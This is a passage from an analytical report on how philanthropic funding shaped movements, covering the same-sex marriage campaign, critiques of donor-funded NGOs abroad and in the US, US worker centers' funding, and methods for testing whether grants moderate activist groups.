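The fight for same-sex marriage began with little help from foundations or the large gay rights groups. In 1990 three Hawaii couples asked the American Civil Liberties Union and Lambda Legal, a gay rights law group, to challenge the state's ban. Both declined. A local lawyer took the case at half his normal rate, and the couples raised money from small donors. In 1993 Hawaii's supreme court ruled that the ban was sex discrimination, which the state would have to justify. Opponents responded with new laws, and by 2000 thirty states had refused to recognize same-sex marriages.

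*Philanthropy's Role in The Fight for Marriage Equality* (Soskis, 2018), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, reviews the published histories of what happened next. In 2000 the Evelyn and Walter Haas, Jr. Fund, a San Francisco foundation, discussed with Evan Wolfson how it could support gay rights. Wolfson, a Lambda lawyer who had helped with the Hawaii case, proposed a new organization devoted only to marriage. The fund offered $10 million if he could find matching donations, but he couldn't. It then gave $2.5 million in 2001 to start Freedom to Marry. Like NRDC, Freedom to Marry was founded by a patron and built on an activist's idea.

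In 2003 the highest court in Massachusetts legalized same-sex marriage. The following March, several foundations formed the Civil Marriage Collaborative to pool their grants. The founders included the Haas Fund, Ford, and the Gill Foundation, which the software entrepreneur Tim Gill had started. According to Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, the Collaborative pooled more than $20 million, and its 14 eventual members invested more than $153 million altogether.

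Other estimates of the campaign's cost differ. Wolfson put private donations at $120 million, while Soskis at one point credits the Gill Foundation alone with more than $300 million. The larger figure may include grants for gay rights in general, which are hard to separate from grants for marriage equality.

After voters in eleven states approved bans on same-sex marriage in November 2004, some gay rights groups wanted to retreat from the issue. In February 2005, 26 movement leaders met in Denver at the invitation of the Gill Foundation and the Haas Fund, according to Bridgespan's *Marriage Equality*. In one account that Soskis quotes, a Gill official shut the doors and told the leaders that nobody would leave until they had a plan. According to other accounts, activists were the first to push for a common strategy, partly to attract more funding.

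A working group finished the plan by June, and Matt Coles of the ACLU wrote most of it. The campaign would try to win marriage in ten states, civil unions in ten others, and more limited recognition in another ten. In the remaining twenty, it would work on public opinion. It would seek a national victory from Congress or the Supreme Court only after that. The funders clearly pressed the groups to cooperate, but Wolfson had already been promoting a state-by-state strategy, and Coles was a movement lawyer.

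### New messages and money for lobbying

In May 2008 California's supreme court legalized same-sex marriage, but that November 52 percent of voters approved Proposition 8, which banned it again. Opponents of the ban raised more than $44 million and supporters more than $39 million, so a lack of money alone does not explain the opponents' defeat, though they had fallen behind early in the race.

Afterward, the Collaborative halved the number of states it funded and began asking state groups for polls showing enough support before it would pay for a campaign. Staff at Freedom to Marry studied more than 85 sets of polling data and found that arguments about rights and benefits were not persuading undecided voters. Straight people thought of their own marriages in terms of love and commitment, so the campaign began to talk about those instead. It also featured relatives of gay couples who described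 how they had changed their minds.

In an earlier advertising test in California, support for same-sex marriage rose by 11 points in one county after a week of ads that encouraged empathy with gay couples, and stayed flat in a comparison county. This suggested that such ads could work, but a comparison of only two counties is weak evidence. In Maine, support rose from 47 percent in November 2009 to 53 percent in June 2011, during a large public education campaign. An evaluation sponsored by the Collaborative presented Maine as its best evidence, but opinion was also changing nationally, and a national poll had found majority support in August 2010, before most of the new advertising.

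Voters in Maine, Maryland, Minnesota and Washington all sided with supporters of same-sex marriage in 2012. Supporters raised nearly $42 million in those states, compared with about $11 million for their opponents. The new messages probably helped, but so did the funding advantage, President Obama's endorsement that May and rising public support.

The Collaborative gave its grants to 501(c)(3) groups, which focused on public education and did very little lobbying. As a vote approached, these groups wound down their work, and 501(c)(4) organizations took over the campaign. Freedom to Marry created its own 501(c)(4) arm and raised about a fifth of its money for lobbying and politics. Gill had a separate fund for elections. After New York's senate rejected a marriage bill in 2009, his political operation helped defeat three senators who had voted against it, and the legislature passed a new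 bill in 2011.

The tax code affected which organization did the work and when, but the campaign could still engage in politics because some donors gave money they could not deduct. Political work would have been much harder for a movement that depended entirely on foundations.

### The lawsuits that broke the plan

In 2009 Chad Griffin, a political consultant, organized the federal lawsuit against Proposition 8 that became known as *Perry*. He wanted a Supreme Court ruling as soon as possible. On the day he announced the suit, nine major gay rights groups released a letter opposing federal lawsuits, and Gill attacked the plan as naive at a gathering of donors. They feared a loss like *Bowers v. Hardwick*, the 1986 case in which the Court upheld a law against gay sex.

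Griffin went ahead with the suit because he could raise money elsewhere. The film director Rob Reiner recruited wealthy people in Hollywood, who gave the first $3 million to $5 million. The David Bohnett Foundation, a founding member of the Collaborative, became the largest funder of Griffin's organization, so even the allied foundations split. Once the suit was under way, the established groups decided to help.

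In 2009, leading gay rights groups also told Edie Windsor that it was the wrong time for a lawsuit. She owed estate tax because the federal government did not recognize her marriage to a woman. Roberta Kaplan, a private lawyer, took her case for free and brought in the ACLU. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled for Windsor. On the same day it dismissed the appeal in *Perry* on procedural grounds, which restored same-sex marriage in California but left other states' bans in place. Lower courts began striking down those bans after the *Windsor* ruling.

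*Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 decision that legalized same-sex marriage nationally, also grew partly out of private initiatives. The Court combined cases from four states, and private attorneys had started the suits in three of them. But 37 states already allowed same-sex marriage, and Justice Anthony Kennedy cited the long public debate in his opinion as a reason for the Court to act. The litigants who ignored the plan probably made the victory come sooner, and the state campaigns made it easier for the justices to agree with them.

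### Did marriage displace other needs?

Many gay and lesbian activists had never wanted marriage to be the movement's main goal. Some thought it a patriarchal institution, and others thought discrimination and safety at work were more urgent. In a 2006 statement, "Beyond Same-Sex Marriage", activists and scholars argued for legal protection for many kinds of households. A researcher at the National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy later observed that most of the movement's leaders had been white, well-educated men, whose privilege the researcher thought had helped it succeed.

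Marriage and civil unions received 9.8 percent of foundation grants for LGBTQ causes between 1970 and 2010, second only to the broad category of civil rights. That figure excludes the years after 2010, when Freedom to Marry raised more than three quarters of its total. The complaint is also about more than money, since leaders and volunteers had limited time and news coverage of marriage may have left less room for other issues.

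Some of the money would not otherwise have gone to gay rights. Five of the 25 largest donors to Freedom to Marry were Republicans, who together gave close to $5 million. They probably would not all have given as much to help, for example, homeless gay teenagers. The case that marriage grants displaced other giving is stronger for foundations with broad gay rights programs, which could have chosen other grantees. To measure this displacement, a researcher would need to know what those foundations cut or declined to fund as their marriage grants grew.

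### Control, agreement or good strategy

Funder control explains little about why these movements relied on courts and elections. The gay rights groups became wary of federal lawsuits after *Bowers* in 1986, when foundations were giving less than $1 million a year to gay causes, so their later caution cannot have begun with large grants. Griffin's group defied Gill and the established organizations because it wanted a faster lawsuit, not a more disruptive tactic. The closest thing to disruption in Soskis's history came from Gavin Newsom, the mayor of San Francisco, who needed no grant when he began issuing marriage licenses to same-sex couples in 2004 in defiance of state law.

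Funders influenced how groups worked together and which states got money. They also influenced which cases conservative law firms took, and the results improved when business donors had less say. But Horowitz objected only to how conservatives were using the courts.

A better explanation is that donors and activists agreed with each other and had goals that suited institutional tactics. Marriage is a legal status, so supporters of same-sex marriage eventually needed a court, a legislature or a majority of voters to grant it. Conservative lawyers wanted judges to interpret the law differently, and sit-ins were not an obvious way to achieve that. Going to court did not make either goal moderate. Only 27 percent of Americans supported same-sex marriage in a 1996 Gallup poll, and many conservative lawyers wanted to undo decades of regulation.

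Many of the donors also had a stake in the outcome. Gill and Bohnett are gay, and the companies that paid for Manne's course expected to benefit from a different approach to antitrust. Their gifts were therefore not really patronage, and they are a poor test of how outsiders' money affects a movement. The Haas Fund is a better test, because Wolfson described it as a "nongay foundation". It gave its $2.5 million to Wolfson when many gay rights leaders considered his goal hopeless or misguided.

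## Critiques of donor-funded activism at home and abroad, 1995 to 2017

During the 1990s Western governments, UN agencies and foundations gave growing sums to women's, human rights and development groups in poorer countries. Some scholars and activists there complained of "NGOization", in which a movement becomes a set of professional non-governmental organizations (NGOs) that answer to donors. In the 2000s American radicals made a similar complaint about what they called the nonprofit industrial complex. Much of the money abroad came from governments rather than private foundations, but critics in both settings described the same shift from mass action toward salaried staff, reports and workshops.

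### Women's movements in Latin America and Palestine

The political scientist Sonia Alvarez described a "boom" in Latin American feminist NGOs in a 1999 article based on interviews in several countries. Many feminists had organized against military governments in the 1970s and 1980s. By the 1995 UN women's conference in Beijing, elected governments and foreign donors wanted specialists who could draft policies and run programs. Alvarez worried that governments consulted NGOs as technical experts instead of as advocates, and treated them as if they spoke for women in general. Governments also hired NGOs to run programs that the NGOs might otherwise have criticized.

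Even in 1999, Alvarez regarded these NGOs as part of the feminist movement. In *Beyond NGOization?* (2009), she argued that the term "NGOization" had obscured the crucial "movement work" the NGOs did. She also suggested that the region's feminists might be moving away from the kind of organization that governments and donors had promoted, which would mean that NGOization can be reversed.

Democratization may also have contributed to the change, alongside donor funding. *Strengths and Limits of the NGO Women's Movement Model* (1999), a study of Nicaragua, notes that NGOs and social movements softened their opposition to the state as democracy took hold. People who had fought a dictatorship had reason to work with an elected government even without grants.

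Islah Jad made a similar argument about Palestinian women, drawing on her research and her experience as an activist. She compared NGOs with the women's committees that had helped sustain the first intifada, the uprising against Israeli occupation that began in 1987. The committees were branches of political factions. Their organizers knew local women personally, visited them and helped them when they were in trouble. An NGO reached a "target group" through workshops and the media, and only for as long as a project lasted. It typically had a board of seven to twenty people and a small professional staff. The director usually held the power because he or she could raise money and write the reports donors wanted, often in English.

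Jad's explanation can apply even where donors do not dislike protest, because a project with an end date gives its staff little reason to build a lasting following, even one the donor would welcome. She rejected conspiracy theories and thought the problem was who received aid and who controlled it. According to The Communication Initiative, Jad wrote in a later paper that members of leftist parties began the process themselves. The intifada also wound down around the time of the 1993 Oslo accords, which led to a Palestinian government, so the committees might have lost members even without foreign grants. Jad's account is stronger on how the two kinds of organization worked than on how much participation fell, which she describes but does not measure.

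### Roy's polemic

The Indian novelist Arundhati Roy made the harshest version of the argument in *Public Power in the Age of Empire*, an August 2004 speech to the American Sociological Association that the magazine Frontline later printed. Roy said that India's NGO boom began in the late 1980s and 1990s, as the government cut spending on farming, rural development and public health. In her account, the same loose alliance of Western governments and international agencies that demanded these cuts also paid for the NGOs. She argued that the NGOs calmed people's anger by handing out as charity a little of what they should have had by right. The NGOs also hired local people who might otherwise have joined the resistance, and Roy feared that activism would become a "well-mannered, reasonable, salaried, 9-to-5 job".

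Roy made this argument in a political speech and did not base it on fieldwork. The timing she describes also has a simpler explanation, since a government that closes clinics leaves more for charities to do. She acknowledged that some NGOs did valuable work, and one of her own examples of successful resistance depended partly on professional groups. A local movement against the Maheshwar Dam worked with German, Swiss and American organizations to drive banks and corporations out of the project. Roy insisted that the organizations could not have done this without a strong movement on the ground, which is plausible, but they made the confrontation more effective.

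### Bush on the taming of democracy aid

*The Taming of Democracy Assistance* (2015), by the political scientist Sarah Bush, has much more systematic evidence. Bush studied aid that donors give explicitly to promote democracy abroad, focusing on the National Endowment for Democracy (NED), a private organization that the US government set up in 1983 and Congress funds. In the 1980s most of its programs supported dissidents, political parties and unions. Later it funded more technical work, such as improving local government.

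Bush sorted more than 14,000 programs into twenty categories, such as civic education, elections and human rights. She classified a category as measurable if its programs aimed at a quantifiable national outcome, such as the share of women in parliament, and as regime-compatible if its programs were unlikely to threaten the government's survival. She called programs tame if they met both criteria. Good governance and constitutional programs were tame, for example, but election programs were not, because she thought they could threaten a regime.

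In *Confront or Conform?*, Bush (2013) reported results from an earlier set of more than 10,000 NED programs. Measurable programs rose from about 20 percent of the total in the 1980s to more than half, while programs that could threaten a regime fell from about 80 percent to less than half. This was partly because many countries had become democracies, but Bush found the same change in countries that had remained authoritarian.

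The share of confrontational programs can fall even as their number rises. If a donor goes from funding 100 programs, 80 of them confrontational, to funding 500, with 200 confrontational, the share drops from 80 to 40 percent but the number more than doubles. A dissident might then find it easier to get a grant, even though the typical grantee had become less confrontational.

Bush attributed the change largely to the NGOs that run the programs, which need both grants and dictators' permission to enter the country. Training local officials produces results they can report to a distant donor and is unlikely to get them expelled. Competition for grants made these concerns more pressing. Large NGOs that worked in several countries received as much as 90 percent of NED grants in 1985 but only about half in 2009, as many smaller and local groups applied. Bush also blamed professional norms that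 favored technique and measurement. Heiss and Kelley (2017) use her data to show that the share of NED staff with graduate or professional degrees rose along with the share of measurable programs, though many other things changed over those decades.

Bush argued that donors wanted more confrontation than their grantees delivered, but could not supervise them closely enough to get it. This is nearly the reverse of most versions of the channeling thesis, in which the funder wants moderation and the grantee gives way. As evidence, she found that NGOs based in countries receiving aid ran tame programs more often than NGOs based in donor countries, which American officials could monitor more easily. But local staff also have more to fear from their own government, which could explain the same difference.

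In a roundtable that Carothers (2016) introduced, several reviewers doubted that the NGOs had so much freedom. Hans Peter Schmitz pointed out that donors had approved the tame programs and said researchers should ask why. Richard Youngs wrote that many NGOs hated measurable targets and thought donors had imposed them. Larry Garber, who had long worked on American democracy programs, thought that caution often reflected real danger to the people involved rather than an organization's wish to survive.

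Youngs and Garber also criticized Bush's coding. Youngs noted that a donor could count the protests it supported, so a program could be measurable without being tame. Garber objected that Bush treated all election programs as a possible threat to governments, although many governments now welcome help with running elections. His objection is fair, but it may strengthen her main finding. If election programs became friendlier to governments over time, her method would miss that change and understate the taming.

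Bush said her evidence showed that tame programs had helped some authoritarian governments survive, but not that such programs slow democratization on average.

### Ethiopia's restrictions on foreign money

A 2009 Ethiopian law barred organizations that got more than 10 percent of their money from abroad from working on human rights, democracy and other sensitive subjects. Dupuy, Ron and Prakash (2015), in *Who Survived?*, report that the number of registered local NGOs fell by about a quarter, from 2,275 in 2009 to 1,701 in 2011, while the number of international NGOs fell only from 266 to 262. Most local human rights groups disappeared, as did most "briefcase" NGOs, which barely existed outside their grant applications. Some surviving groups relabeled their work, and others moved into areas the law still allowed.

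The 1,701 surviving NGOs could still accept foreign money if they did work such as digging wells or running clinics. The figure is therefore a better measure of how many NGOs could operate outside politics than of how many could replace their donors. Groups that wanted to stay in human rights had to raise most of their money in Ethiopia, and few managed it. The likely reason Heiss and Chaudhry give is that people in many poorer countries prefer to give to health, education and poverty relief, and that contentious causes may also deter rich local donors.

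Donors also adapted to such laws. *Are Donors Really Responding?* (2023), which uses data on all countries that received aid from 1981 to 2012, finds that donors reduced funding in countries that restricted NGOs and moved some of the remaining money away from politically sensitive causes. A government can thus shift foreign funding toward less political work even if donors' preferences stay the same.

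The Ethiopian case supports the critics' claim that organizations give up political work to keep their grants, since many did so. It gives little support to the hope that a movement will become bolder once its NGOs lose foreign money. Mass protests that began in 2014 and 2015 helped bring a new prime minister to power in 2018. Professional NGOs did not lead them, but the protesters' grievances over land and political exclusion did not depend on what happened to the NGOs. Ethiopia replaced the law in 2019, and *Seven Years On*, an assessment by the nonprofit-law center ICNL, finds that organizations used their restored access to foreign money to resume work they had stopped.

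### INCITE! and the nonprofit industrial complex

INCITE! Women of Color Against Violence, a radical feminist network founded in 2000, learned in early 2004 that the Ford Foundation would give it $100,000, and began planning a multimedia tour and a conference. That July, Ford withdrew the grant because INCITE! had published a statement supporting the Palestinian liberation struggle. INCITE! raised money for its projects through house parties, T-shirt sales and appeals to individuals.

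Members of Congress had been pressing Ford over its grants to Palestinian groups, and Ford had recently barred grantees from promoting violence, terrorism, bigotry or the destruction of any state. It was partly protecting itself, as it had been in 1969. Ford objected to a political position rather than to a tactic such as a sit-in or blockade, so the case is little evidence of how funding affects tactics. It is also an example of selection rather than transformation, because INCITE! kept its position and lost the money.

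In 2007 INCITE! published *The Revolution Will Not Be Funded*, a collection of essays that grew out of a 2004 conference. Duke University Press reissued it in 2017. The collection reprinted part of Robert Allen's critique of Ford's grants to CORE and included interviews about the NGOization of the Palestinian movement. Dylan Rodríguez, a scholar of race and prisons, and the geographer Ruth Wilson Gilmore wrote the most theoretical essays.

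Rodríguez's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In the 1960s and early 1970s, the US government used surveillance, infiltration and prison to break up radical movements.
2. From about the mid-1970s, the government and wealthy donors also offered the left tax exemptions, grants and careers in legal organizations.
3. To keep these benefits, activists must make their work acceptable to the state and to donors, and over time they stop imagining more radical aims.
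4. Therefore the nonprofit system works alongside repression to control dissent, and a movement that depends on it cannot overturn the existing order.

The first premise is well documented. The second dates the start rather late, since Ford was funding CORE in 1967, but nobody disputes that nonprofits grew after that. Most of the disagreement is over the third. MALDEF did what Ford wanted but SCLC did not, so Rodríguez's conclusion is too strong as a general rule, though it could still describe what usually happens.

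Gilmore's argument is more modest. She borrowed the term "shadow state" from another geographer, Jennifer Wolch, for the nonprofits that deliver services governments once provided:

1. As governments cut public services, they paid nonprofits to provide some of them, under rules that discouraged political work.
2. Small grassroots groups that provide no such services still use the same legal form and compete for grants tied to specific projects.
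3. These conditions encourage them to specialize, professionalize and worry about their own survival.
4. Therefore they risk putting the organization ahead of the movement, and should remember that their purpose is "to gain liberation, not to guarantee the organization's longevity".

Gilmore wanted funders to give more general operating money, and noted how much conservatives had achieved with it. She did not tell every group to refuse grants. Her advice would be useful even if only some funded groups lose sight of their purpose.

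### Replies to the critics

Losing or refusing grants does not keep a movement radical. SNCC received little foundation money, yet it fell apart within a few years of its greatest influence. MAYO turned to elections after its Ford money stopped. Occupy Wall Street relied on small donations, and police cleared its New York camp after about two months in 2011. Like funded groups, these groups faced repression, internal disputes and changing political opportunities. Critics who attribute every funded group's decline to its funding need to explain why unfunded groups decline in similar ways.

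Some funded organizations have also supported more militant people. The Highlander Folk School in Tennessee, which had a grant from the Emil Schwarzhaupt Foundation in the 1950s, trained Rosa Parks a few months before the Montgomery bus boycott and hosted student sit-in leaders in 1960. The Mexican American Unity Council passed some of its Ford-derived money to MAYO. Rodríguez could answer that the system tolerates a few such cases, but the activists at Highlander helped end legal segregation.

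The third reply is that many people can't afford to organize for free. Someone who could earn $15 an hour gives up $15,600 a year by doing twenty hours of unpaid movement work a week. A student with wealthy parents may manage that for years, while a home health aide with two children probably can't. Refusing grants can therefore shift leadership away from the people whose grievance the movement represents. The INCITE! book recognizes this problem, and in it Madonna Thunder Hawk, a veteran of the American Indian Movement, recalls that activists once organized without salaries by living cheaply and sharing what they had. Dues or a community-controlled fund can also pay modest wages, so a group that refuses foundation money doesn't have to rely entirely on volunteers.

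### Which claims can be tested

Roy's claim about jobs is one of the easiest to test. A researcher could follow activists who applied for NGO jobs and compare how often those hired and those narrowly rejected later joined protests. Researchers could test Jad's argument by using membership rolls and attendance records to check whether participation fell before or after donors arrived. To test Bush's argument, they could check whether the same NGO runs tamer programs when a donor monitors it less closely. This would avoid comparing local groups with foreign ones that face less danger.

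Rodríguez's broader claim is harder to test because almost any outcome can seem to fit it. A grantee that becomes moderate can be read as controlled by the system, and one that stays militant as a harmless exception the system allows. But his argument implies that the authorities treat groups inside the nonprofit system more gently than equally disruptive groups outside it. Comparing arrest records for groups inside and outside the system that used the same tactics in the same city could test this.

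## Worker centers and their dependence on foundations, 1992 to 2026

A worker center is a local nonprofit that offers services to low-wage workers, campaigns on their behalf and helps them organize. Most centers serve immigrants, often in jobs that unions have struggled to organize. Like many of the groups that critics of the nonprofit industrial complex had in mind, they depend mostly on outside money. Unions rely on dues and sometimes strike, so the labor movement allows a comparison between outside-funded and member-funded groups that most movements don't. Worker centers rarely strike, perhaps because of who funds them or because their members have too little power to do so.

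Janice Fine, a labor scholar, made the first national count of worker centers. *Worker centers*, her 2005 summary of the study for the Economic Policy Institute, reports at least 139 centers in 32 states, up from five in 1992. Of the 139 centers, 122 worked specifically with immigrants. Fine and Nik Theodore listed 172 centers in 2012. Griffith and Gates's *Worker Centers* (2020) cites a 2018 count of about 226 as the current figure. Some of the growth may reflect better searching, since Fine thought in 2005 that for every center she had found, there were probably two other groups doing some of the same work.

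### What a center can do that a union cannot

A union normally tries to win the support of most workers at a workplace. If it succeeds, the employer has to bargain with it and, under many contracts, deduct dues from paychecks. A worker center usually organizes people by city, neighborhood or ethnic group, and it has no contract or payroll deduction. Most of the centers in Fine's study had 500 members or fewer, and many required people to earn membership by volunteering or taking a course on workers' rights.

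Worker centers spend much of their time recovering unpaid wages. Staff call the employer, file a legal claim, and organize a picket if the employer still doesn't pay. Fine found that the average center recovered between $100,000 and $200,000 a year. Some centers targeted whole industries. Korean Immigrant Workers Advocates (KIWA) picketed ten restaurants in Los Angeles's Koreatown and held long boycotts of three. By its own estimate, the share of the neighborhood's restaurants paying the minimum wage rose from about 2 percent to more than half over several years. Strikes were much less common than pickets and boycotts. Fine thought that centers had achieved more through state and local policy than through direct pressure on companies.

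Federal labor law lets worker centers use some tactics that it denies to unions. The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees who act together, whether or not they have a union. But it bars "labor organizations" from secondary boycotts, which put pressure on one company to influence another. A related law requires labor organizations to file detailed reports on their finances and internal affairs. A group counts as a labor organization under these laws if it exists at least partly to deal with employers over matters such as pay and working conditions.

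In 2006 the National Labor Relations Board issued guidance that the Restaurant Opportunities Center of New York was not a labor organization, even though it had negotiated lawsuit settlements with restaurants. The Labor Department reached the same conclusion two years later. Business groups and Republicans in Congress still argued that many centers were unions in disguise.

Griffith and Gates defend the exemption partly by arguing that most centers are too small and too dependent on outside donors to bargain with employers. If a center that wanted independence from foundations raised enough in dues to negotiate regularly with employers, it might become a labor organization and lose the right to call secondary boycotts.

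### Who pays for the centers

For *Sizing Up Worker Center Income (2008-2014)*, Gates, Griffith and colleagues (2018) collected tax filings for 104 centers in 2012. They added union spending reports and a directory of foundation grants because the tax forms do not separate gifts from unions, foundations and individuals. The table compares their results with Fine's earlier survey of 40 organizations.

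| Source of income | Fine's survey, published in 2006 | Gates and colleagues, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations | 61% | At least 21% |
| Government | 21% | At least 16% |
| Program services, such as training and legal help | Not available | 12.4% |
| Members' dues | Very little | 1.8% |
| Unions | Not available | About 1% traced |
| Contributions with no identified source | Not available | About 43% |

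Foundations did not necessarily become less important between the two studies. The grant directory was incomplete, and if every unidentified contribution had come from a foundation, the 2012 share would have been about 64 percent. Individuals certainly gave some of that money, so the real share was below that. Fine's 61 percent may also be too high for centers in general, because she mostly studied ones that experts considered advanced and promising, and these may have been unusually good at winning grants.

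Foundation money was concentrated in the largest centers. Gates and colleagues found no foundation grants for 38 percent of the centers in their sample. Grants supplied an average of 7 percent of income at the smallest centers and 32 percent at the eight largest, each of which had an annual income of more than $2 million. Those eight had at least $29 million of the sample's $78 million in total income. If foundations supplied 32 percent of that $29 million, the eight centers got more than half of all the grants the researchers could trace. This estimate is rough, partly because the directory counts a multiyear grant as income in the first year.

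The median worker center had an income of $410,010, while a Washington, DC, local of the hotel workers' union UNITE HERE had about $4 million. The Adelante Alabama Worker Center in Birmingham, which also works locally, had $548,444 in 2019, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *List of alt-labor groups included in study*. That is about a seventh of the UNITE HERE local's income. The years differ, and Birmingham is smaller than Washington, but the gap is too large for either difference to explain much of it.

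Dues could not easily close this gap. To collect the median center's annual income in dues, a center with 500 members would have to charge each of them $820 a year, more than 5 percent of what someone earns in a full-time job at the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. A few organizations have done better, and two of the largest in the 2012 sample each collected about half a million dollars in dues. But most centers would need far more members to do without outside money.

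The outside money is also unpredictable. Gates and colleagues found that a center's growth in one year was a poor predictor of its growth in the next, and that large centers were no more stable than small ones. Fine reported that many foundations stopped funding a group after about five years, so centers constantly had to look for new funders. Some added programs that did not fit their goals to qualify for a grant.

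Resource dependence theory predicts this kind of pressure. But Fine also found that most of the money that centers raised was for organizing and advocacy, and that foundations gave them very little specifically for social services. The Neighborhood Funders Group, an association of grantmakers, had commissioned her study with the Economic Policy Institute, so she had some reason to be kind to foundations, but she still advised centers to rely on them less.

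### Training, business ventures and national groups

*Whose Movement Is It?* (Frantz and Fernandes, 2018) argues that some national organizations that grew out of worker centers have stopped challenging exploitative working conditions. It attributes this partly to strategic philanthropy, in which a foundation chooses its own goals and funds groups to carry them out. As Gates and colleagues summarize the argument, foundations encouraged the larger national groups to form alliances with employers, train workers in job skills and start businesses. These activities help some workers get better jobs but do not force other employers to improve bad jobs.

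The argument is plausible for the national groups, where the foundation money was going, but less convincing for the typical small center, which got little of it. Training is also weak evidence of moderation, because many unions run apprenticeships and still strike.

The business ventures could also be an attempt to become independent of foundations. The Century Foundation's *Organizing's Business Model Problem* describes how groups without union dues depend on limited and inconsistent grants. Many have looked for other income, in some cases by starting businesses to pay for their organizing. Frantz and Fernandes are right if a center opens a business because a foundation asked it to, rather than to free itself from foundations. To tell the difference, a researcher would have to know who proposed the business and what the center did with the profits.

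Business lobbyists, by contrast, complain that foundations fund too much confrontation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Emerging Role of Worker Centers in Union Organizing* calculates that twenty "activist foundations" gave $106.3 million over three years to worker centers and the organizations that support them. The largest recipients included the National Domestic Workers Alliance and the Restaurant Opportunities Center. The Chamber represents employers, so it has an interest in making the centers look threatening. Still, employers would have little reason to worry about this money if it reliably kept workers quiet.

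### Foundations and California's farmworkers

Erica Kohl-Arenas's *The Self-Help Myth* (2016) makes the most detailed case that foundations discouraged labor confrontation. The historian Alice O'Connor, reviewing the book in HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2016), describes it as three case studies of anti-poverty and farmworker activism in California's Central Valley since the 1960s. The valley is one of the country's richest farming regions, but many of its farmworkers are very poor. According to the publisher's summary, Kohl-Arenas argues that philanthropy directs attention to how poor people behave and away from the unequal power that keeps them poor.

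In 1965, California grape pickers began a strike that grew into a national boycott, and by 1970 the union led by Cesar Chavez and Dolores Huerta had won contracts with most of the state's table-grape growers. In *Philanthropy and Inequality*, Kohl-Arenas (2015) reports Huerta's recollection that many organizers in the movement's early years strongly opposed taking outside money. According to Kohl-Arenas, foundations in the region paid for teaching farmworkers to improve their own lives and communities, an approach known as self-help, but not for strikes or boycotts.

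A later program brought in growers as partners and, to keep them involved, trained farmworkers in "a culture of compromise", a phrase from the book quoted in Aidnography's *The Self-Help Myth (book review)* (2016). The workers learned to improve their skills and productivity and took leadership courses. In a passage reprinted in the Agricultural Justice Project's *Topics in focus*, Kohl-Arenas observes that farmworkers had become responsible for saving the industry as well as themselves. She adds that these partnerships keep much "off the table".

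A program that needs growers to attend its meetings can hardly help workers picket those growers' farms, even if its funders don't forbid strikes. Kohl-Arenas provides strong evidence of how such a program limits what its participants can do.

This account is weaker on what the farmworkers would have done without the program. Chavez's union had lost most of its contracts by the end of the 1980s, long before the partnerships with growers. Many of the valley's workers were also undocumented and risked losing their jobs and being deported if they attracted attention. Some advocates had concluded that cooperating with growers was the only strategy left. The foundations may have turned people away from strikes, or they may have offered an alternative to people who had already given up on striking.

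### Tomato pickers and fast-food workers

The Coalition of Immokalee Workers, a worker center for Florida tomato pickers, took foundation money and still used confrontational tactics. During the 1990s it organized strikes against growers. In 2001 it called a national boycott of Taco Bell, which bought tomatoes from companies that employed the pickers. In March 2005 Taco Bell's owner, Yum Brands, agreed to pay an extra penny a pound for tomatoes, money its suppliers were to pass on to the pickers. It also agreed to work with the Coalition to improve conditions in the fields.

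The Coalition's boycott of Taco Bell shows that foundation grants do not always prevent disruption. Grants may still affect ordinary centers, because the Coalition had an unusually good target. Taco Bell had millions of customers who could eat somewhere else, and it could end the dispute by paying a penny more per pound of tomatoes. A center trying to recover wages from an obscure contractor cannot threaten a similar loss of customers.

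The law also left the Coalition freer to use boycotts. Federal labor law excludes farmworkers, so it does not stop employers from firing them for striking, but it also does not ban their organizations from secondary boycotts. California has protected farmworkers' right to organize since 1975, and Florida has no comparable statute. If legal protection for strikes were the main reason workers confront employers, California's Central Valley should have seen more confrontation in these years than Immokalee, Florida.

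In November 2012, some fast-food workers walked out of restaurants in New York, and over the next few years the strikes spread to many other cities. Most of the campaign's money came from a union, the Service Employees International Union (SEIU). Its national organization alone reported $307 million in revenue in 2012, about four times the combined income of the 104 worker centers that Gates and colleagues studied.

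Fast-food workers were in a weak position to strike because they changed jobs often and managers could replace them easily. Most walkouts lasted only a day, and the strikes worked mainly as publicity for a $15 minimum wage, which New York and California adopted in 2016. The workers could take part because SEIU supplied organizers and lawyers and wanted them to strike.

SEIU's money was also outside patronage, since it came from the dues of janitors, nurses and other members who did not work in fast food. Outside money can therefore pay for strikes when the patron is willing, as the Garland Fund was in the 1920s. Unions have more reason than most foundations to fund strikes, because their leaders answer to members who may benefit when other workers' wages rise, and because a strike may eventually bring in new members. A foundation's trustees gain nothing similar and may worry about the foundation's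 tax status or their friends in business.

The source of money therefore explains the fast-food strikes better than the workers' ability to strike does. For the tomato pickers, the choice of target seems to have mattered more than either. They had foundation grants and little power over growers, but they found a company they could hurt. In the Central Valley, the workers were vulnerable and the funders wanted cooperation. Either could explain the lack of strikes there, so that case cannot show which mattered more.

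Union money and foundation money are also becoming harder to separate. The AFL-CIO and several foundations created the LIFT Fund to support partnerships between local unions and worker centers. According to InfluenceWatch, a website run by the conservative Capital Research Center, the Ford Foundation gave the fund $7 million in 2021 to start a program for worker organizing in the South. A center that uses one of the fund's grants to picket an employer has the backing of both unions and foundations.

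## Tests of whether money moderates groups or moderate groups get money, 2000 to 2026

Groups with foundation grants tend to protest less than groups without them. This could be because grants make groups moderate, which critics often treat as proven by the pattern, or because foundations avoid groups that protest. Statisticians call this an identification problem, since either cause would produce the same data. Since about 2000, researchers have tried to separate the two explanations by using larger samples and following organizations over time. However, several of the best studies measure government money or the growth of staff-run groups, not foundation grants.

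### The comparison a researcher would want

Suppose foundations fund 40 of a movement's 100 groups. In the year after the grants, 4 of the 40 funded groups (10 percent) hold a disruptive protest, compared with 24 of the other 60 (40 percent). At least three sequences of events could explain these figures.

| History | Funded groups that protested the year before | Other groups that protested the year before | Effect of the grants |
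|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations chose quiet groups | 4 of 40 | 24 of 60 | None |
| Grants made the groups quieter | 16 of 40 | 24 of 60 | 12 fewer groups protest |
| Foundations chose quieter groups, and protest fell everywhere | 16 of 40 | 42 of 60 | None |

A researcher who followed only the funded groups would see the number that protested fall from 16 to 4 in both the second and third histories. In the third, though, the share of groups that protested fell by 30 percentage points among both funded and unfunded groups. Researchers can detect this with a panel study, which follows the same organizations for several years, if they include groups that got no money.

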